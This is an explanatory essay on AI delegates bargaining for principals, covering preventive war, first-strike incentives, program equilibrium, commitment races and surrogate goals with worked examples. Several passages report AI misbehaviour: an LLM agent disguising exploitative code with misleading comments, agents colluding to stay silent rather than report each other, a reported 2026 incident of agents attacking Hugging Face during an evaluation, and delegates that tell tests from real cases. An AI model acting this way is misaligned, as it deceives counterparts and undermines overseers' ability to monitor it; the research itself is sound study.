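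This peaceful result can fail if one small transfer changes the odds abruptly, as handing over a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, the jump in the odds must be at least d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that fighting destroys. If d is 0.2, the jump must be at least 0.25. Powell considers jumps that large less plausible between states bargaining over land. They may be more likely with AI assets, since transferring a single data centre or a copy of a leading model could change what a side can do.

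### Preventive conflict over AI itself

Most writing on AI and preventive war is about states racing to build artificial general intelligence and does not consider AI delegates that bargain for people. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out what would make such a war more or less likely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who feared that American AI would threaten their survival. They doubt that AI could give any country that much power, but the fear alone might be dangerous. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

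Patell and Guest think uncertainty makes reassurance easier, because a rival may not be sure that overwhelming AI power is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it against them. The worked example supports this view. If B isn't certain that A's chance will rise by 0.3, B would fight only if the expected rise exceeded 0.25. B would therefore have to think the rise more than about 83 percent likely, again assuming that B makes the offers. Few forecasts about AI justify that much confidence, but a government might still have it.

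They add that rivals may expect an American lead to be temporary, so a promise of restraint would only have to last until those rivals caught up. But a temporary lead can also give the leader a reason to attack. Suppose A has reached 0.7 and expects to fall back to 0.4. It can get 0.56 by fighting and at most 0.52 by waiting, so A, now the declining side, has as much reason to fight as B had before. Where a rival's next model can erase a lead within months, each side may have this reason to fight in turn.

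Patell and Guest name two problems with promises of restraint when power is shifting. In the power shift problem, a penalty that would deter a country today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. In the type shift problem, the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds, and great power might itself change what they want. The type shift problem could arise sooner with delegates, since a principal can replace or retrain one without a change of government.

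### When moving first improves the odds

A first-strike advantage means that a side is more likely to win if it attacks first than if its opponent does. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if B does, and that each side loses 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting. A will hold back only if its share of a settlement is more than 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. B will hold back only if A's share is less than 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. No division meets both conditions, so under any settlement at least one side expects to do better by attacking.

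Both sides would still prefer an even split, which gives each 0.5, to attacking at the same time with even odds, which gives each 0.4. But a side that attacks while the other holds back gets 0.6 and leaves its opponent with 0.2, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

In general, no split is self-enforcing when moving first raises a side's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. Here the gain is 0.4 and the costs are 0.2. If the odds were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the gain would be only 0.1, and any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would hold.

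Powell explains how a first-strike advantage resembles preventive war. By bargaining instead of attacking, a side gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe this shift as essentially instantaneous. Delegates can't divide it into smaller steps by bargaining faster.

Some technologies favour attackers without causing this problem. Fearon shows that if attacking takes fewer resources than defending but is no more likely to succeed, the range of stable settlements narrows, but promises don't become impossible to keep. A cyberattack that simply takes few resources is therefore less dangerous in this respect than one that leaves the other side unable to respond.

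Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to rule out every settlement. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more often make other causes of war worse. In the example with odds of 0.55 and 0.45, the range of settlements both sides would accept is 0.1 wide, compared with 0.2 if moving first brought no advantage. That leaves less room for a mistaken guess about what the other side will accept.

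Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that a large, rapid shift in power isn't enough to cause war. They model war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. A surprise attack becomes tempting when the victim can't credibly threaten to make the war long and costly. The attacker counts on a quick settlement, since both sides want peace and have reason to settle soon after the first attack. A delegate known for accepting almost any reasonable deal could therefore be a tempting target, even though the same trait makes ordinary bargaining more likely to succeed.

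The threat of retaliation can remove the temptation to strike first in nuclear standoffs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable the prize must be for a first strike to be worthwhile. Suppose an attacker loses 1 by launching a strike, has an 80 percent chance of disarming the enemy, and loses another 100 if the strike fails. The prize must then be worth at least (1 + 0.2 × 100) / 0.8, or about 26. Doubling the damage from failure nearly doubles the required prize. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make a country wait. But the model assumes that the first country to build AGI dominates completely, which Patell and Guest consider uncertain.

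Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think that believing in such dominance is itself dangerous because it encourages an all-out race. They propose making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, drawing on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the example, resilience would bring the odds of 0.7 and 0.3 closer together. A firm could similarly keep backups and a second supplier, so that a rival's delegate gains little by suddenly cutting off deliveries.

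### Less time for people to step in

Speed could increase the advantage of striking first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons might destroy command systems, or nuclear weapons themselves, quickly enough to prevent retaliation. Speed could also leave no time for a person to review a decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects automating warfare to reduce the time for decisions in a crisis. It adds that adversaries can manipulate AI systems, and that officials who don't recognise this may rely on them too much.

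A fight could also start without any single system choosing to start it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes escalation that arises from interactions between automated systems, human decisions and pressure to respond. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) observes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow a crisis down until tempers cool. A delegate that answers every move within seconds leaves them no time to do this.

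*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the closest test so far of how time pressure affects current agents. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, twelve of which had an explicit deadline. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale where 450 and above meant using nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant a full strategic exchange.

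GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, often by dropping the restraint its opponents had learned to predict. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at about 850 in both conditions, so deadlines don't have this effect on every model. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

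The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Payne thinks the time limit is the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. The limit applied to the number of turns, not to how quickly the agents had to think, so the result is weak evidence about machine speed. It is stronger evidence about preventive conflict, because a losing side that knows its defeat becomes final on turn 15 is in much the same position as B just before A's rise.

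### Faster detection and deliberate delay

Fast delegates can also make promises safer by detecting breaches sooner. Suppose A gains 0.01 of the stake for each day that it secretly breaks an agreement, and loses 0.1 when B finds out and ends it. If B needs a month to notice, A gains about 0.3 and loses 0.1, so cheating is worthwhile. If B's delegate notices within a day, A gains only 0.01 and still loses 0.1, so A does better by keeping the agreement. This works only if B can still respond after the first breach. Faster detection would not help Fearon's gunslingers, because the one who is shot first can't shoot back.

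*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times are somewhat likely to increase escalation in the near term in wars that begin between smaller powers. AI-generated disinformation is also somewhat likely to make crises harder to calm, although better early-warning and communication tools could offset or reverse this. On balance, the paper finds that AI's effect on these wars is somewhat likely to make a conflict between great powers more probable. But it leaves some counterarguments unresolved, including the possibility that AI helps crisis management as much as it harms it.

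Early warning adds a risk when the response is automatic, because a false alarm could start the war that the warning was meant to prevent. If a delegate checks for an attack a thousand times a day, and one check in a million gives a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 31 percent. A person with an hour to investigate might recognise the mistake, but a delegate that must respond at once may not have time to.

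Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state attacks because deterring its rival indefinitely would take more resources than trying to remove the threat. If two equal sides each spent 0.15 of the stake per round on defences, peace would be worth 0.35 to each. A war that destroyed 0.2 of the stake and left the winner with no need for defences would be worth an expected 0.4 to each.

How well a built-in delay works as a safeguard depends on who has to wait and before doing what. Suppose a delegate must announce any attack a day ahead, which gives a person time to cancel it and the other side time to prepare. Suppose also that an attacker who gives this warning wins only 45 percent of the time. Fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

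| Rule | A's chance if A attacks | A's chance if B attacks | Shares for A that both sides will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gives warning | 0.7 | 0.3 | none |
| Only A gives warning | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| Both sides give warning | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

A delay does by far the most good when it binds both sides. Even a delay that binds only A makes a peaceful settlement possible again, but on terms that favour B, so a principal has reason to ask that the other side be bound by the same rule before accepting it. The delay should apply to starting a fight, not to defending against one. If A's delegate also had to wait a day before responding, and A's chance of winning after a surprise attack fell to 0.2, B would insist that A take less than 0.3 while A would insist on more than 0.35, so no peaceful settlement would be possible.

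The same rule could avert the preventive fight in the first example. If giving warning lowers any attacker's chance of winning by 0.05, B expects 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 from attacking now. If B waits, A will be able to get only 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 by fighting, which leaves up to 0.48 for B. But this depends on A still giving warning once it is the stronger side, when a surprise attack would give it a better chance of winning.

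## Fifth step: see whether agreements between agents can be made binding

A rule that both sides announce attacks a day ahead, like any truce, keeps the peace only if each side expects the other to obey it. Suppose A and B in the first-strike example have agreed to split the stake evenly and not to attack. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 |
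| A attacks | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |

As the fourth step showed, both sides attack and each gets 0.4. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the cheating example in the first step. It is also one-shot, meaning the two sides play it once and can't punish each other later. Each side could hand the decision to a program and let the other side read that program before anyone acts, instead of relying on a spoken promise.

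### A promise in the form of a program

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each side submit a program that reads the text of the other side's program and then chooses an action. He proposes that both sides submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

If both sides submit this program, the texts match and each side gets 0.5. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 0.4, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. It works even if the two sides never deal with each other again, because A's program detects that B's is different before either side has acted.

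Programs of this kind make peace possible but not certain. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its program if the other side keeps its own. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs may not have the authority to carry out their choices. Something else must then ensure that each side does what its program chose.

Exact matching is brittle. If two firms wrote their programs separately, a renamed variable or an extra space would be enough to start a fight. The firms would have to agree on the text in advance, and any update to one copy would break the match. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that exact matching also prevents cooperation with a different program that would make all the same decisions.

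### Programs that tolerate different code

A program could instead look for a proof of what the other program will do. Andrew Critch and his co-authors designed DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") to do this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will hold back against it. If it finds one, it holds back, and otherwise it attacks. No opponent can exploit it, because its proof system proves only true statements.

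When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, it holds back only if it can prove that it will hold back, which looks circular. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim. Here the claim is that DupocBot holds back against its copy. If a short enough proof of this exists, DupocBot will find it and hold back, which makes the claim true. This meets the theorem's condition, so a proof exists, and both copies find it if the maximum proof length is large enough.

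CupodBot reverses the burden of proof and holds back unless it can prove that its opponent will attack. Duclaux and colleagues show that DupocBot attacks CupodBot while CupodBot holds back, which would leave CupodBot's principal with 0.2 in the example. A delegate that trusts others until it finds evidence of danger could therefore lose to one that requires evidence of safety. They argue from symmetry that the two programs must act in opposite ways, because swapping the two actions everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. DupocBot never holds back against an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks.

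DupocBot can also attack a program that would have held back, if the proof that it would hold back is too long for DupocBot to find. Whether this happens against one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. They established their results with about 159,000 lines of machine-checked code, because running the proof searches would be impractical.

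*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) uses a simpler method, simulation. Its program usually runs the other side's program to see how it would respond, then copies that response. If both programs always did this, the simulations would never end, because each program would simulate the other simulating it. Oesterheld's program therefore holds back without simulating anything in a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. Against an opponent that always attacks, the program holds back only 5 percent of the time, so the opponent gets 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.41, less than the 0.5 it would have got by holding back.

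Both methods take computing time, while Tennenholtz's simple comparison needs almost none. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* accounts for this by reducing a player's payoff the longer its program runs, and still proves a general result about which outcomes programs can support.

### How much conditional commitments can achieve

A conditional commitment is a binding promise or threat that depends on what the other side has bound itself to do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that doesn't involve software, a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses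 do so, they cooperate. Jackson and Morelli's tough leaders profit because unbiased leaders pay them to keep the peace, whereas a flexible lawyer gives a tough one nothing. An AI developer could offer a delegate with a similar published policy.

Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement would then have to name a definite price for every advertisement the other might place.

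Their theorem covers any game between two players who each choose among finitely many actions. A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself even if the other player tries to minimize that payoff. In the first-strike example, it is 0.4. Under the theorem, conditional commitments can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least its security level, including the efficient ones. Each player can still choose to make no commitment.

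Tennenholtz had already proved a similar result for programs that make any random choices separately. Kalai and colleagues add lotteries that both players control together. Suppose two sides can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. If a fair coin toss decides who gives way, each side gets 5 on average. If the sides randomise separately with the same odds, each averages at most about 3.1. They can make a coin toss that neither can rig by each naming heads or tails at the same moment. Side A gives way if they match, and side B if they don't. The odds are even as long as at least one side chooses at random.

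The theorem requires complete information, which means that both sides know the game and everyone's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that without it, conditional commitments can support only outcomes in which no type of player would do better by posing as another type. In the tough-or-soft example, the two sides could avoid every fight if A demanded 0.6 from a tough B and 0.8 from a soft one, but commitments alone can't support this plan because a soft B would submit the tough B's program. Commitments could support an even split with both types, since B would then have no reason to pretend. DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this limit by adding verifiable disclosure, so delegates that can bind themselves may still need an auditor to verify what they disclose.

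### When language models write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play games of this kind. They first checked whether models understand strategic code. Each model read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best performer, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 percent of the time when they had scrambled almost every name in the code. Today's models are much more capable and may do better.

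The researchers then had agents built on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play two games. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. In the Coin Game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost 2 points when its opponent took a coin of its colour. Each program could read its opponent's current code as it played. The agents played ten matches, and after each one they could also study the code their opponents had used and write new programs.

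The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where that would help. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Both they and the purely score-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately. The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could last.

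These results are only weak evidence that programs can bind agents. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and doesn't need to read code. The chance to retaliate within the ten rounds could therefore explain much of the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to settle on cooperation.

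In a separate test, pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The agents wrote their code independently, and the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over 20 rounds. This suggests that programs can cooperate without having identical code. But the instructions also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, so the similarity of the code may not explain the cooperation.

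Readable code can still mislead. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and exploit it. The agent planned to include a decoy function and comments describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program left out the decoy but did predict the opponent's moves. To look harmless, it did this with helper functions copied from the opponent's code.

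### Partial transparency

Two firms' delegates will rarely see each other's complete code. One might have only the name of the company that built the other, or its answers to some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. A more cautious program needs stronger evidence before it cooperates. With a caution level of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if both could see each other's complete code.

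Their experiments used eight simple programs in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available evidence removed, from 0 to 1. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but at 0.48 there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium. Every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up there. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the evidence concerned how programs behaved, and 0.07 was enough when it concerned their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

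The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on how Duclaux and colleagues treat a few matches whose outcomes they could not prove. Under the opposite assumption about those matches, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The broader pattern is more useful for designing a disclosure rule. A little more disclosure may achieve nothing until the other side has enough evidence to act on, and the amount it needs depends on how cautious its delegate is.

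### Cooperation against other people

Cooperation between two delegates can harm everyone else. Many shops promise to match any competitor's price, and Kalai and colleagues note that this can make the monopoly price each shop's best choice. A shop that cuts its price gains no customers if its rivals immediately match the cut. Delegates that read each other's pricing programs could keep prices high in the same way without discussing them.

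Duclaux and colleagues worry most about AI systems whose developers use them to check one another. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation then means that both stay silent, so more transparency between them makes oversight less reliable. The paper mentions reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which seemed individually irrational. Agents may cooperate like this for reasons unrelated to reading each other's code, so the incident is only loosely related to the model.

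If both delegates are rewarded for closing deals on any terms, their agreements could also harm their own principals. A principal that lets the other side see its delegate's code should therefore insist on seeing any commitments the delegates make to each other. A regulator may need the same access when agreements cover prices or market shares.

Being able to predict the other side can also prevent cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compare one of their agents to those in a 2023 paper by Kovařík and co-authors on players that simulate each other. Suppose B can send A a valuable shipment by one of two routes, and A can either pay for it or raid one route. An honest trade gives each side 3. A successful raid gives A 5 and costs B 5, while a raid on the wrong route costs A 3. If A has to guess, a raid is worth (5 − 3) / 2 = 1 on average, so A pays. If A can simulate B's delegate and learn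 the route, it raids. B expects this and sends nothing, so both get 0 instead of 3.

A would be better off if it could prove that it could not simulate B's delegate. B could also safely send the shipment if simulating the delegate reduced A's payoff by more than 2, because the raid would then be worth less to A than the honest trade.

### From programs to deployed delegates

Program equilibrium assumes that each side can read the other's program, that the other side will use that program, and that nobody can overrule it. A deployed neural network may meet none of these conditions.

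Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that feeding one network's weights (its numerical settings) into another would take too much computation and have no clear meaning, partly because different weights can produce the same behaviour. They propose having language models write strategies as ordinary code that other language models can read and respond to. A firm could do this for a narrow task such as setting prices. It would be harder for a delegate judging an unfamiliar dispute, because much of the relevant reasoning happens inside the network.

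Readable code doesn't help if its owner can replace it without the opponent noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, then programs that make no random choices can support only the outcomes that were stable without them. In the first-strike example, both sides would attack, just as they would without the programs. They apply the same reasoning to a delegate that can tell a test from a real case.

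A check doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose A's program has probability m of detecting a swap before the attack, and if it does, it attacks at the same time as B. If B swaps its program and attacks, it gets 0.4m + 0.6 × (1 − m), or 0.6 − 0.2m. Once m reaches 0.5, this is no better than holding back. If striking first gave B a 90 percent chance of winning, a successful surprise would be worth 0.8 and m would have to be at least 0.75. Checking that the other side is running the inspected copy, as described in the third step, raises m.

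Such a check doesn't cover attacks that A prepares by other means. A could also shut the delegate down and negotiate in person. To meet DiGiovanni and Clifton's requirement that players bind themselves completely, A would have to give up this power. A principal has good reason to keep it, since the delegate may be making a terrible mistake.

Punishment may also come later outside Tennenholtz's game. In the game, a computer reads both programs before anyone acts, so the punishment comes at the same time as the breach. Outside it, B may learn of the breach only when its factory stops working. A program can then cancel transfers it hasn't yet made, but it can't restore stolen data or bring back people who have died.

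### Deposits, escrow, courts and monitors

Ordinary enforcement depends on what the parties do, so it doesn't require anyone to read a network. Suppose A and B each give a deposit to someone they both trust, and lose it if they attack. When B holds back, attacking now gives A 0.6 minus the deposit, so A does better by holding back too if the deposit is above 0.1. If the deposit is above 0.2, A does better by holding back even when it expects B to attack. A loses the deposit after any attack, whether its delegate malfunctioned or A swapped or overruled it.

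The holder must be able to establish that an attack took place and who launched it. If it can do so only half the time, the deposits must be twice as large. If the lost deposit goes to the victim, B could profit by faking an attack from A.

A deposit can also help secure a promise that one side will later be strong enough to break. In the preventive example from the fourth step, A promises B an even split but will later be able to get 0.56 per round by fighting. If a round is a year and A discounts the future at 5 percent, the extra 0.06 a year is worth about 1.2 today, so the deposit would have to exceed about 1.2 years' income from the whole stake. If A could make the final demands once it was stronger, it could take 0.76 a year, and the deposit would have to exceed 5.2 years' income. A also has to pay while it is still weak, to a holder that it can't threaten later, and few states could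 find one.

Escrow works well for exchanges. A third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, so neither side can take what it was promised without delivering its own part. Escrow is much less useful for a promise never to attack, because that promise is never completed and the third party can never release what it holds.

For firms under the same legal system, a contract often binds them better than any program could. Kalai and colleagues describe contracts as conditional commitments, since each party's promise to honour the contract depends on the other's. A court can also interpret a vague term or excuse an honest mistake, which a program that attacks after any mismatch cannot do. If a plaintiff settles a $100,000 lawsuit for $50,000, a court would normally dismiss a second suit over the same claim, so the defendant doesn't need to know anything about the plaintiff's delegate.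 Courts are slow, but that matters little if money can repair the harm and the party at fault can pay. Courts offer much less protection against a counterpart that is bankrupt, anonymous or beyond their reach.

Outside monitors can supply the evidence that a court or deposit holder needs to enforce an agreement, though they don't enforce anything themselves. In a first-strike dispute, a monitor has to notice preparations early enough for the other side to respond. Monitors can also watch for collusion, which the colluding delegates have no reason to report.

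Software can enforce deals that are too small or too fast for a court, provided the promised action takes place inside the system that checks it. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Two delegates trading computing time, for example, could each lock a deposit in such a program, which would release the payment on delivery. The program responds to every breach that it measures directly, and the principals lose money if they override their delegates. But if the dispute is over whether a shipment was damaged or who started a cyberattack, the program has to rely on an outside report, and the parties again need a monitor they both trust.

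## Threats and demands that delegates cannot withdraw

A program or deposit that holds a delegate to a truce can also hold it to a demand. Suppose two delegates are dividing a stake of 1, and each must demand either 0.4 or 0.6. If both demand 0.4, they split the remaining 0.2 and get 0.5 each. If only one demands 0.6, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 0.6, they fight, and each ends up with 0.1.

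| | B demands 0.4 | B demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A demands 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If A merely announces that it will take nothing less than 0.6, B has little reason to believe it, because A would rather lower its demand than end up with 0.1. But suppose A's delegate can't lower the demand, and B knows this. B must then choose between 0.4 and 0.1, so it takes 0.4. A gets 0.6 because it gave up the option of lowering its demand.

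Thomas Schelling argued that a party can make a threat believable by limiting its own later choices. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, only the other can still swerve. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes another of Schelling's examples, in which two climbers are roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

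Threats are tempting because, unlike promises, they don't have to be carried out when they work. A principal who expects the other side to give way may therefore think too little about what happens if it doesn't.

### The race to commit first

Suppose each delegate can either bind itself immediately to demanding 0.6 of the stake or wait to learn what the other has done. If one binds itself and the other waits, they get 0.6 and 0.4. If both wait, they split the stake evenly. If both bind themselves, they fight. These are the same payoffs as in the table, so deciding whether to bind itself immediately is the same problem for a delegate as deciding how much to demand.

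The game has two equilibria in which one side demands 0.6 and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines which side that will be. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random with the same odds. If B demands 0.6 with probability q, A expects

0.6 − 0.5q from demanding 0.6, and 0.5 − 0.1q from demanding 0.4.

These are equal when q is 0.25. Each side then demands 0.6 a quarter of the time, they clash in 6.25 percent of cases, and each gets 0.475 on average. Both would do better if neither demanded 0.6, but then either side would gain by switching to it.

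Kokotajlo (2019) worries in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could get caught in such races. An agent that chooses actions only for their expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a believable threat, even one the other side created on purpose. Concern for reputation usually limits this, since giving in to one bully invites others, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

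An agent comes second in this race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier, so it may prefer not to look. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is especially strong when others can observe an agent's reasoning and act on it. The agent then can't bluff, and it has a reason to commit before it has thought for long. This is a problem for delegates that let the other side inspect them, because inspection makes their threats believable as well as their promises.

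Agents can clash even if they commit only to resisting bullying. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs commit early to punishing bullies but disagree about what a fair request is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

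The disagreement can be small. Suppose A and B are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fight. A values every dollar equally. B's satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, so $100 is worth only twice as much to B as $25. The Nash solution gives A $66.67, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $61.80. If A is bound to take no less than $66.67 and B to concede no more than $61.80, they will lose the whole $100 over a difference of less than $5.

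B could do better by refusing only some of the time. Clifton mentions such a proposal, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for agents with different standards of fairness. If B accepts the demand for $66.67 92 percent of the time, A averages about $61.33, slightly less than the $61.80 it could have had for certain by asking for that amount. A therefore gains nothing by asking for more than B considers fair, and if A does so anyway, they fight 8 percent of the time instead of every time.

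### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see the danger might not wait. They would all benefit from thinking longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others, so an agent might bind itself while it still understands the situation poorly. Kokotajlo hopes that an agent foolish enough to fall for this argument would also fall for many other arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to do much harm, but he wouldn't rely on it.

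Kokotajlo responds to the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. People find lifelong commitments hard to make, but an AI might bind itself simply by changing its code. Its threats could also be more believable and more destructive, and some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against. Besides, people do make such threats, especially where no authority can stop them. Even so, he is not certain that commitment races are a large problem.

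*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, at first argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Because of a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, the post then retreated to the narrower claim that the method might still keep a slight overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster.

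Better technology for making commitments won't remove the problem. Clifton points out that agents, however credible or transparent, must sometimes commit without knowing what others have committed to. Making commitments more credible could even increase total losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats.

In the example, suppose an attempt to bind a delegate to a demand of 0.6 works only one time in ten, and the delegate otherwise demands 0.4. Each side has reason to make the attempt every time, because the other is unlikely to succeed. They clash in 1 percent of cases, and each gets 0.496 on average. If binding always works, they clash in 6.25 percent of cases and the average falls to 0.475.

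Today's delegates can't commit very reliably, since their principals can usually overrule them. This makes their promises hard to trust, but it also lets two principals withdraw incompatible demands their delegates have made. Anyone who removes the power to overrule delegates in order to secure a treaty should check that a delegate can't use the same commitment mechanism to make a threat.

Clifton suggests using conditional commitments to provide a fallback. If the delegates' first demands were incompatible, they would try a second bargaining procedure, and a third if that also failed. But the prospect of a second chance may affect what they demand at first.

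### Why a milder clash can leave both sides worse off

Suppose the two principals sign an agreement that limits the damage from a fight, so that each gets 0.3 after a clash instead of 0.1. If q is the chance that the other side makes the high demand, a high demand is now worth 0.6 − 0.3q, and a low demand is still worth 0.5 − 0.1q. These are equal when q is 0.5, so each side makes the high demand half the time. They clash in 25 percent of cases, and each averages only 0.45. If a clash left each side with 0.4, demanding 0.6 would never be worse than demanding 0.4, and both could end up demanding 0.6 every time.

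The agreement would have helped if the delegates had gone on bargaining as before:

| | High demands by each side | Clashes | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash leaves each side 0.1 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.475 |
| A clash leaves each side 0.3, and delegates adjust | 50% | 25% | 0.45 |
| A clash leaves each side 0.3, and delegates bargain as before | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4875 |

A surrogate goal is one way to get the result in the last row. It is an extra goal that a principal gives to a delegate so that threats will be aimed at something the principal doesn't really care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's agent leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about stopping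 Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

For this to work, the substitute threat must cost Alice as much as the original one and must not harm Bob. Alice must also believe that Bob's agent takes both threats equally seriously. If she thinks the agent would ignore a threat to burn money, she will go back to threatening Bob with the advertisements.

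If Bob's agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no particular reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could encourage her to use it by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one. But if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal or didn't understand it, the change would only make the agent less willing to give in when she threatened something that really hurt Bob.

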